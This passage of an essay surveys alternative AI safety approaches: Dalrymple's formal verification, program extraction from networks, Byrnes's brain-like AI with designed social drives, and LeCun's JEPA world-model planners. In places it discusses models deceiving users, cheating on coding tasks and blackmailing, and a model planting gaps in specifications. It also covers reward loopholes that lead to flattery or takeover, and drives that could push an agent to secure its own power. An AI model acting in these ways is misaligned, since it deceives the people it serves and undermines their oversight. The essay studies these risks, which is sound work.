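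He argues that language models are different because they process human literature before they start to optimise for goals. He thinks it would be almost impossible to design rewards that led a network from random weights to good values by RL alone. In his view, pretraining gives a network a fairly good explanation of goodness before any reward is involved.

This is nearly the opposite of Bengio's premise that imitating people is itself dangerous. The two do agree about RL, which Dalrymple blames for models' tendency to cheat on coding tasks. Dalrymple's argument doesn't count directly against Scientist AI, which would start from random weights but would not learn from rewards for results.

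Dalrymple's conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. He cites emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour, and argues that good behaviour can spread the same way. He also relies on long conversations with the models, but admits that he can't pass that evidence on to others. Gabriel Alfour objected that models still deceive their users, and that people who spend a long time with a chatbot adapt to it without noticing. Dalrymple accepts that models often deceive, but says they can understand goodness without reliably acting on it.

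Anthropic's experiments on teaching Claude reasons are better evidence for his view, since training on ethical advice improved behaviour in tests very different from the training data. But those experiments measured how often a model misbehaved in particular situations, which falls far short of showing that a much more capable successor would be safe.

Dalrymple puts the remaining risk at 5% to 8% and calls it unacceptable. He would let language models run critical systems only if they are required to use formal verification, and he wants large teams of them to rewrite critical software with proofs before hostile AIs can attack it. His original plan was meant to work without trusting the models at all, but he now mostly wants proofs to catch the mistakes of models he considers well-meaning.

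Ammann is more cautious and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much they can help with verification depends on how reliable and aligned they are.

### Learning with a network, running code

ARIA's plan would have put a neural network in control once there was a proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro think that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks. They argue that networks have an advantage in learning because small changes to their weights make small changes to their output, so training can improve them step by step, while a search through all possible programs has no such guide. Once a network has learned an algorithm, they argue, ordinary code could run that algorithm just as well. They therefore propose training a network on a task, extracting its algorithm as readable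 code, proving that the code meets a specification, and discarding the network.

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues automated the extraction for small networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their program, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. The network reads its input one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. MIPS then simplifies the network, looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in those states, and searches for the simplest formulas that connect them.

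One task was to add two binary numbers. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of the network's internal states, the points fell into four tight clusters, which stand for two bits: the output digit and the carry. If a and b are the next digits and c is the carry from the previous step, the correct rules are short:

- The output digit is 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

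Two 20-digit binary numbers have about a trillion possible pairs, so testing the network on every pair would take a long time. The code repeats one step that has only eight possible inputs. Anyone can check that in all eight cases

a + b + c = output digit + 2 × new carry

and it follows that the program adds numbers of any length correctly. For longer numbers, no amount of testing the network could establish as much.

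MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved the remaining 19. All the tasks involved short lists of whole numbers, and the researchers had left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

Extracting programs from transformers, the type of network behind language models, is harder. *Weights to Code* (2026) proposes a transformer designed so that a program can convert it into Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines another restricted design and finds that accuracy can fall as training turns the network's soft choices into the definite ones that code requires. One extracted program correctly counted seven occurrences but could not output seven, though a reader of the code can find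 a fault like that.

*BlockCert* (2025) starts from an ordinary pretrained transformer, extracts the mechanism of one block at a time, and attaches a certificate that a simple program can check. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews two other lines of work that aim to prove things about a network's behaviour, and notes that both still handle only small models.

Even perfectly extracting a chatbot's language model into code would not be enough to guarantee its safety. A specification for addition fits on one line, but nobody can write a specification for good advice. The code would also reproduce whatever had led the model to blackmail people, spread across a program far too long for anyone to read.

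Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless call proof the only path to controllable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every case the axioms allow has a proof. They reason that if no proof of a computer's safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This holds for a computer that behaves exactly as its mathematical description requires. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, though lacking one is still a reason to be careful. A real machine may also not match its description, as with the tank's stuck sensor, so a proof doesn't rule out an attack on the hardware.

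### Code written with its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested having a language model write the code directly, and eventually the proof too. This approach has advanced much faster than extraction. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models, given only the specification, wrote verified code 82% of the time in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% of the time in two others.

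People are much slower. The seL4 microkernel, a verified operating system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The success rates don't show how much of that labour AI could replace, because the benchmark tasks are separate problems and the parts of an operating system have to work together.

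A better test is software that people already use. Early in 2026, the organisation that develops the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library. The rewritten version comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

That guarantee is valuable, but a program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy it too. The guarantee also doesn't cover a corrupted file that an attacker sends to the decompressor. Someone would have to think of these further requirements and write specifications for them. ARIA's cybersecurity projects will face the same problem, which is a good reason for its plan to have an independent red team attack each system after every eight weeks of work.

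### What machine-checked mathematics changes

AI has also become much better at proving theorems. According to SoTA Letters, DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checkable proofs in Lean in 2024 that were good enough for a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems now write far longer proofs. The difficulty of writing long proofs used to be one of the main reasons to think guaranteed safe AI was impractical, but it is now a much smaller obstacle.

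Proofs about software usually need less ingenuity than proofs in mathematics and more patience with a great many cases, which suits AI agents well.

Specifications are easier to check in mathematics than in engineering, because they don't depend on facts about physical systems, such as how often a valve jams. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can compare that sentence with the formal version in a few minutes and let software check the proof. The classification of finite simple groups takes longer to compare, because its statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, but mathematicians agree on the definitions.

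Faster proofs can therefore shorten a project only by the time it spends on proofs. Suppose a project takes 20 months, with 16 spent on proofs and 4 on the world model and specification. If AI writes the proofs 100 times faster, the project takes about 4.2 months, and even instant proofs could not bring it below 4. AI can draft the world model and specification too, but people still have to find the mistakes, and no checker can verify that a formula means what they intended. Ammann accepts this, and expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is funding tools that would help people audit them by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

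The agents that write these proofs are pretrained language models, as were most of the AI components in Dalrymple's original plan. The checker catches faulty proofs but not flaws in the specifications, which the agents also draft. A misaligned model could deliberately leave a gap in a specification that its reviewers don't notice.

Ordinary training could create such gaps without any bad intentions. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use ARIA's tools to train their models, because a proof has to cover every case and is harder to fake than a passed test. But if a model writes both the specification and the code, and training rewards it whenever the code is proved to meet the specification, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a weak specification.

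## Brain-like AI with designed innate drives

Bengio and Dalrymple wanted to replace or contain language models because the models might do harm. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects somebody to replace them anyway with something more capable and far more dangerous, which he calls brain-like AGI. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do what people do without help, such as founding companies or inventing new sciences. Brain-like AGI would learn by the same methods as a human brain, but it would have human drives only if its designers built them in. Since 2022, Byrnes has been trying to work out which drives it should have, in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* and many later posts.

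### Why copied kindness would disappear

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that next-token pretraining is safer than RL and is the reason today's models are mostly nice. But he expects more capable AI to get its abilities from a brain-like form of RL, and to lack the good behaviour that language models copy from human text. Its goals would depend on its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that would make it care about people.

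Pretraining on text in which people use a word in a certain context directly makes the network more likely to output that word there. Byrnes thinks human brains have no such mechanism. Someone who hears a sentence learns to predict the sounds, but won't repeat it without some reason to. You may take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, but you become less likely to if the skateboarder is someone you despise.

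Suppose an agent with no social drives watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but it joins the queue only if it already wants ice cream. Similarly, if it watches people help each other, it learns that helping earns trust, and it will help for as long as trust is useful to it.

Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. As an illustration, he guesses that a model's chance of solving a hard mathematical problem is 10^−50 with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RL on problems that a program can check. On those figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. But the later stages still make a correct answer 300 times more likely. If a pretrained model deceived people 0.1% of the time and the later stages increased deception by the same factor, it would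 deceive them 30% of the time.

Byrnes has a similar worry about present models. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence. RLHF removes most of the rudeness and incoherence, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of kindness, so the ratio between them stays the same. RL based on outcomes rewards whatever works, and he thinks this increases the share of treacherous kindness. Here he largely agrees with Bengio. Brain-like AI would not have kindness copied through pretraining.

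A reader objected that almost any kind of AI can mix imitation with RL. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about a clever woman, Alice, whose brain has an extra module that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in similar circumstances. He expects the module to hinder her, because she could no longer ask Bob what he was talking about when he said something nonsensical. This is a fair point about someone who can already think, but it is less convincing about the start of training, when copying people might save a system a lot of trial and error. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself. If developers of brain-like AI found imitation useful in the same way, some of the copied kindness might survive.

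### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, which he revised in January 2026. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its early outputs are random, and it learns everything it knows during the animal's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of what it does. For example, it produces goosebumps in the cold, and it rewards the learning subsystem for getting food when the body needs it.

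These rewards help explain why similar learning algorithms make squirrels good at burying nuts and people good at gaining status. Byrnes calls the sources of such rewards innate drives. Together, these drives make up the brain's reward function. In an AI system, programmers would write them as code.

The steering subsystem has no direct access to what the learning subsystem has learned. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird is about to seize a mouse. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise that pattern, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. So the brainstem has its own crude visual system, with a fixed connection to the circuits for running away. Byrnes thinks this is why brains process sight, taste and smell twice.

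An AI might need some innate drives to become intelligent. Curiosity is probably one, at least early in training. Compassion isn't necessary, as far as Byrnes can tell, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and still understand the world and other people well. Programmers could also write drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects them to do this by default, and to leave compassion out unless somebody works out how it functions and persuades them to include it.

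### How a thought is kept or dropped

Byrnes models human decisions as a form of RL in which the brain evaluates thoughts before it acts on them. A thought can be a plan, a memory or an image. It goes through these steps:

1. The learning subsystem proposes a thought that is compatible with what the senses report, such as "I'll walk to the bakery".
2. Hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors read the thought. Each forecasts one innate signal, such as a sweet taste or pain, and one of them guesses how good the thought is overall.
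3. The steering subsystem combines these forecasts with its own information, such as how hungry the body is, and gives the thought a score.
4. A thought with a high score stays, leads to further thoughts and can move muscles. A thought with a low score disappears, and the learning subsystem proposes another.
5. What happens next corrects the predictors, and the learning subsystem gets better at proposing thoughts that score well.

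Suppose a hungry person thinks of going to a bakery, and the predictors forecast 0.8 for sweetness and 0.3 for cold. If the steering subsystem calculates the score as 10 × sweetness − 5 × cold, the plan scores 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 and the person keeps it. After lunch, the weight on sweetness falls from 10 to 1, so the score is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and the person thinks of something else. If the bakery turns out to be closed, the sweetness predictor will forecast less sweetness next time.

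Animal experiments give this picture some support. Recordings from the hippocampus show rats at a fork in a maze imagining one route and then the other, as they would if they evaluated one thought at a time. In another experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shied away from it. When researchers then made them short of salt, the rats approached the lever immediately, before tasting the water in that state. Their learned guess must still have been that the lever was bad, so something else overruled it. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem overruled the guess because it received a forecast of salt while the body needed some. Other theories might also explain the result.

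### How compassion could attach to a learned concept

Compassion is harder to build in than a taste for sugar because the tongue can detect sugar, but no sense organ can detect that a friend is unhappy. Children have to learn that concept, and each child's brain stores it in different neurons. The genome therefore has to attach a drive to a concept whose location varies from brain to brain. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, first posted in 2024).

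The solution relies on the predictors, which can use any concept the learning subsystem has formed as input. Suppose a boy sees his friend Zoe stub her toe. His brainstem has had crude detectors for faces and voices since birth, and a predictor trained to forecast their signals has learned to detect when he is thinking about a person. He has also hurt himself often enough for other predictors to learn which of his concepts go with pain. When he pays attention to Zoe, his own concept of pain briefly becomes active, so his steering subsystem receives a forecast of pain together with the signal that he is thinking about a person. A fixed rule turns this combination into a bad feeling if he regards her as a friend, and into a good one if he regards her as an enemy. Because he regards Zoe as a friend, thoughts about helping her now score well.

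Byrnes calls the friendly version Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward uses the same circuit when Zoe is also paying attention to the boy. As Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the boy then feels good if Zoe seems to, so he wants her to like him and what he does. In time he can imagine her reaction when she isn't there, and Byrnes thinks that pride and the wish to follow social norms grow out of this.

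To build the same thing into an AI, designers would need to find the AI's concepts of human emotions. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn these concepts by watching a lot of video, after which designers would look for them inside the network. Ordinary machine learning could supply the detectors for faces and speech. Designers could also set the AI to treat everyone as a friend, which would remove spite. However, an AI that never felt a certain emotion might fail to recognise it in people, because the circuit works by briefly imitating what the other person feels.

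Much of this neuroscience is Byrnes's own hypothesis, as he acknowledges. He adds that neuroscience never has a consensus. Researchers have published dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes his examples as pointers to the kind of algorithm a project should look for, not as complete and accurate accounts. He admits that his two subsystems resemble the discredited triune brain theory, in which a mammal's "new brain" sits on top of a reptile's. But he says both subsystems are ancient, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of each.

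Other researchers have reached views similar to Byrnes's. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis, though its author was already sympathetic, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. Jeff Hawkins, who also works on brain-like AI, divides the brain in much the same way but doesn't expect catastrophic accidents. So even if the division is right, it may not settle how dangerous such AI would be. If Byrnes is wrong about people, an AI reward function could still work, but he could no longer use human behaviour as evidence that it does.

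### Human-like instincts or goals set by designers

Byrnes describes two routes to safety in *Two paths forward*. Designers could decide what the AI should want and build and correct it until it wants that, or they could give it something like human social instincts and let its values develop from there. The routes can overlap. He argues that raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough, because without social drives it would learn how kind people behave but not want to be kind. He compares this to psychologists' attempts to teach psychopaths to care about others, which only make them better at faking empathy.

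Designers who want to set an AI's goals directly have to write them in code. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "do what my supervisor wants", and simpler reward functions have loopholes. One program learning to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Rewarding an AI for people's immediate approval would teach it to flatter them. Rewarding it for their eventual approval would be worse, because the surest way to earn that might be to take over the world and brainwash everyone.

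Correcting the AI as it learns is also difficult. Suppose people label its statements honest or dishonest, and it learns to like making the honest ones. If they keep labelling, they will eventually have to judge statements about new technology that they don't understand, and they will label convincing lies honest. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing to update, since human values keep changing in the same way. The problem also affects the social-instinct route if designers have to label the AI's concepts of emotions.

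Byrnes is more optimistic about social instincts, but that approach lacks a detailed model of human emotions, which he doesn't know how to get soon. It also lacks a way to predict what the instincts would lead to in a mind much more powerful than any person's. Sympathy Reward on its own would produce an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting what people want.

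The two drives would have to be balanced. Byrnes argues that extremely weak sympathy would do nothing and extremely strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should do good without taking over. He accepts that the argument isn't airtight.

Suppose an AI scores each plan as s × happiness, plus 10 points if the plan respects people's wishes. Leaving people to live as they like gives 5 units of happiness, and drugging them gives 9. The AI drugs them if

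9s > 5s + 10

or s > 2.5, which leaves a comfortable range of safe settings. But a more capable AI might find a way to rewire people's brains that gives 1,000 units of happiness. It would then do this whenever s is above about 0.01, and with s that low, sympathy would hardly affect its everyday behaviour. The safe range can shrink almost to nothing as the AI gets better at finding extreme plans.

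Byrnes would reply that pride isn't a fixed 10 points. An AI that took pride in respecting people could also look ahead, so it would notice and object if its actions were gradually shifting social norms towards the heroin drips. This might work if the penalty for overriding people grew as fast as the temptation, but he has no way to ensure that it does. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected more generally that any single score, however cleverly designed, leads to extreme solutions if a capable system optimises it hard enough. The commenter would use reward design only alongside other measures, including pretraining.

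### What human kindness proves

Byrnes is hopeful mainly because people have reward functions and most people aren't ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that reinforcement learning can produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. Sociopaths are an exception, but they also lend his view some support because they seem to lack some of the relevant drives.

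Many people with normal instincts have been cruel to anyone they regarded as an outsider or an enemy, which is a bigger problem for the programme. Byrnes notes that people partly choose whom to feel sympathy for, and that ignoring somebody's suffering can be more comfortable. An AI might feel no sympathy for humans, as most people feel none for bacteria. It might also extend its sympathy too far and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

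Another difficulty is that a superintelligent AI could be far more powerful than the people around it. Most people live among others who are about as strong as they are and might catch them cheating. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught, but a superintelligent AI could come up with plans that left no chance of that. On reflection, he finds that he avoids lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he hardly minds annoying people with something he is sure is true. He concludes that he is honest mostly out of pride, and that such motives can survive great power if they develop in the right way. His other evidence is that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, seems to have stayed fairly sane and humble. His introspection and this single example are weak evidence about how an AI that nobody could stop would behave.

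He wants to study why people differ, starting with the extensive research on personality. If inherited differences in the strength of drives explain why some people care more about truth or others' wishes, designers could choose the better settings for an AI's drives.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether human instincts are the right model at all. It argues that an AI's motives don't need to resemble a person's as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets, which is an easier standard than good character in all circumstances. According to the essay, though, an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

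Byrnes currently favours an AI that would be a blunt, curious truth-seeker. It would read everything, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and explain the options to people without acting on them itself. He suspects that some people are scrupulously honest because they were born with a strong dislike of being confused, which social instincts then turned into pride in being clear and truthful. An AI might develop honesty in the same way. If designers instead rewarded it mainly with one person's approval, it would probably just learn to seem honest, since that is easier.

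Byrnes says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse. The programme has no proved bound on the probability of any harm, and Byrnes doesn't claim one. Bengio's theorem depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but Bengio has at least specified what to measure. Byrnes still has to list his plan's assumptions and devise tests for them.

No brain-like AGI exists to test, but researchers could build small agents with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, let them grow up among equals, and then make one much more powerful than the rest. If it soon began to exploit the others, that would be a bad sign for the whole approach. Continued kindness would be encouraging, but a small agent can't find the most worrying extreme plans.

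### The forecast and the language models of 2026

Byrnes's programme matters most if language models never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they never will, regardless of the data, RL or software that developers add, although he says he could be wrong. His example of an ability they lack is writing a business plan, founding a company and increasing its revenue to $1 billion a year without any human help.

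People can do such things, so some learning algorithm must be able to. Byrnes thinks it is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome and the cortex repeats much the same structure about 100 million times. Once somebody discovers the algorithm, he expects training a human-level AI to take about one gaming graphics card, a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. These figures are based on his opinions about what the brain computes, and nobody can check them until such a system exists.

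Language models have improved a lot since he wrote that. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year earlier they had all failed the hardest problem. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with answers that formal proof checkers verified.

None of this strictly contradicts him, because he did not predict that language models would stay bad at mathematics. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regrets using the word "plateau". He compares language models to chess engines, which get stronger with every version but will never take over the world. He thinks language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential. The announcement of his revised series, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI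 Safety"*, identifies a large gap in language models' ability to plan and carry out long projects independently.

The comparison with chess engines isn't very convincing, because a chess engine gets better only at chess, while language models have improved at mathematics, programming and conversation at the same time. The forecast is also hard to refute if every new ability is counted as something language models were always going to be good at. The billion-dollar company is a clearer test, and no AI is known to have passed it. So the forecast hasn't been proven wrong as of 2026, but it looks less likely than in 2025.

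One of Byrnes's secondary predictions has fared worse. He expected language models to help discover brain-like AI only in the way earlier research software did. But if the missing idea is simple in hindsight, as he says many proofs are, systems that settle open mathematical questions might well find it. That would bring his scenario closer and make it more urgent to know what reward function to use. He wrote in 2025 that he wasn't sure he cared whether people or language models made the discovery, because the dangerous period would come afterwards either way.

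The evidence about behaviour is mixed as well. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* invited him after noticing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes can reply that imitation still provides most of the model's abilities. He thinks RL on results makes models more competent but somewhat less trustworthy. Developers can reduce this loss of trustworthiness, for example by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. In Anthropic's experiments on blackmail, misbehaviour fell during RL on tasks meant to make the model harmless, so not all RL has this effect. If models stayed trustworthy even when most of their abilities came from RL on results, that would be strong evidence against his account, and researchers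 could get it without first building brain-like AI.

Even a good reward function would help only if developers used it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that almost nobody who combines neuroscience with AI studies the brain's reward function, since most study how the rest of the brain learns. He also says that most people trying to build brain-like AI, including some of his colleagues at Astera, either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to prevent. He has criticised Yann LeCun on these grounds, although LeCun's design also relies on built-in objectives.

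## Agents that plan with a learned world model: LeCun's design and active inference

LeCun's design relies mainly on built-in objectives for safety. He wants an agent that learns how the world works mainly by watching it, then chooses each action by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Designers would write the cost function, so in principle they could make the agent safe by giving harmful outcomes a high cost. Active inference, which Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed, leads to a similar agent, but its goals take the form of beliefs about what will happen. Neither design needs next-token pretraining or rewards from human raters.

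### A planner with a fixed cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an agent into six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores the agent's "discomfort" in those states. The actor adjusts the sequence to minimize the predicted cost, carries out the first action, and starts again. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. Engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, but LeCun's agent would learn its model from observation.

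The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and no learning can change it. Designers might set it low when a legged robot stands up or people nearby are happy, and high when the robot is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. The other part, a trainable critic, learns to forecast the intrinsic cost of future states. LeCun (2023) calls the approach objective-driven AI, and in his talks he adds guardrail terms to the cost, which are meant to keep the agent safe whatever its task. A simple version is

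cost of a plan = distance from the goal at the end + w × predicted harm along the way

where w is how heavily harm counts. Suppose a robot arm can move a hot pan straight across a table or around the edge. The straight route ends 0.2 units from the goal and has a 10% chance of hitting somebody's hand. The detour ends 0.3 units away and is harmless. With w = 10, the straight route costs 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2 and the detour costs 0.3, so the arm takes the detour. A cleverly worded request can't talk it out of this, as long as it plans every action and the request can't alter the cost.

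### Predicting representations

The world model is the hardest part to build. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore uses one network, the encoder, to turn each frame into a list of numbers called its representation. A second network predicts the representation of what comes next. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of each molecule.

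When both networks are trained to reduce the prediction error, they can bring it to zero without learning anything if the encoder turns every frame into the same numbers. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) takes the target representations from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first encoder's weights. Training does not directly adjust the second encoder's weights to reduce the prediction error.

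Ignoring unpredictable details makes prediction possible, but it can remove details that matter for safety. For example, a guardrail can't penalise damage to a thin cable on the floor if the encoder has learned to leave thin cables out.

### What the robots can do

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with parts of each clip hidden. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of its movements. A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the finished result. The planner samples possible actions, keeps those whose predicted results look most like the picture, samples more around them, and repeats.

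The researchers tested it in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
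| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The system planned an action in 16 seconds, while a model that generates video took four minutes. But for the pick-and-place tasks it needed two extra pictures of intermediate steps, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final result, it succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. π0.5, a model that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials, but only 5% of grasping trials and no lifting trials. The comparison is loose because the two models had different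 training and different kinds of goal. The clearer result is that RoboJEPA's prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew, and its planning improved as the error fell. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the larger ones.

Two papers from 2026 improve the method. *Slot-JEPA* represents a scene as separate objects and succeeded in 86.1% of simulated robot tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, learns directly from pixels with 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on much larger models.

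LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company says its systems will be "controllable and safe", as quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In September 2026, its head of world models said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

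These experiments are good evidence that an agent can plan with a JEPA world model, but they hardly test LeCun's case for safety. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA minimise only the distance between the predicted final state and the goal picture, with no intrinsic cost or guardrail. If the arm knocks a glass outside the camera's view off the table on the way, the plan scores no worse than a careful one.

A guardrail would also need a different kind of prediction. LeCun's 2022 paper requires a world model that can represent several possible futures, but RoboJEPA's model predicts only one. Its training penalises the absolute size of the error, and the best single guess under that penalty is the median. For example, a number might be 1 if somebody's hand is in the way of the pan and 0 if it isn't. When the chance of a hand is 10%, guessing 0 gives an average error of 0.1 and guessing 1 gives 0.9, so a well-trained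 predictor predicts 0. The straight route then has a cost of 0.2 instead of 1.2, and the arm takes it. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, a JEPA variant that represents this uncertainty has been tried only in theory and toy experiments.

### Do errors compound in language models?

LeCun has several objections to language models. He told Manyika that they don't search for answers, and that fine-tuning can't cover the endless list of questions people might ask. He and Randall Balestriero also found in October 2026 that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, as reported by Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. But his best-known argument, which he has made in talks since 2023, is about compounding errors. If each token has an independent probability e of taking an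 answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but real mistakes are neither independent nor always permanent. Most tokens in a program follow almost automatically from the ones before, so the risk is concentrated in a few decisions. Models can also notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a model that has gone off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. Over a long answer, it is then on course

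0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of the time, and that figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer.

By late 2026, agents built on language models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write long proofs that software checks step by step. If each token had an independent 1% chance of introducing a permanent error, a 10,000-token proof would be correct with a probability of about 2 × 10^−44. LeCun could answer that these agents are no longer pure language models. He accepts that generating many candidates and picking the best is a form of search, though a very primitive one. But this answer would limit his argument to pure language models, which hardly anybody uses for long tasks.

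The argument still has some force for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in 20 is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error is 61% over 1,000 tokens and 0.7% over 10,000.

Errors also compound in LeCun's own agents. A JEPA world model predicts several steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input, and Assran and colleagues found that accuracy drops as the chain gets longer. Zholus and colleagues first trained RoboJEPA on chains of two predictions. When the robot arm then had to reach around a kitchen appliance, smaller models often did better than larger ones. After training on chains of ten, larger models were reliably better. The planner also observes the scene again after each action, much as a programming agent reruns its tests after each change. Compounding errors are therefore a poor reason to prefer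 one design to the other.

### Who writes the cost?

In the robot experiments, a person takes a photograph of the goal. A general-purpose agent would need an intrinsic cost that covers everything it must not do. LeCun's paper gives examples of this cost but no code for it. Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what the code should be.

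Some of the drives LeCun gives as examples could make an agent harder to control. If an agent is built to avoid a low battery and people might decide not to recharge it, the agent has a reason to secure its own power supply. Curiosity gives it a similar reason to avoid people who might leave it with nothing new to do. Designers could leave out the battery drive, but Byrnes suspects that an agent needs curiosity to learn at all.

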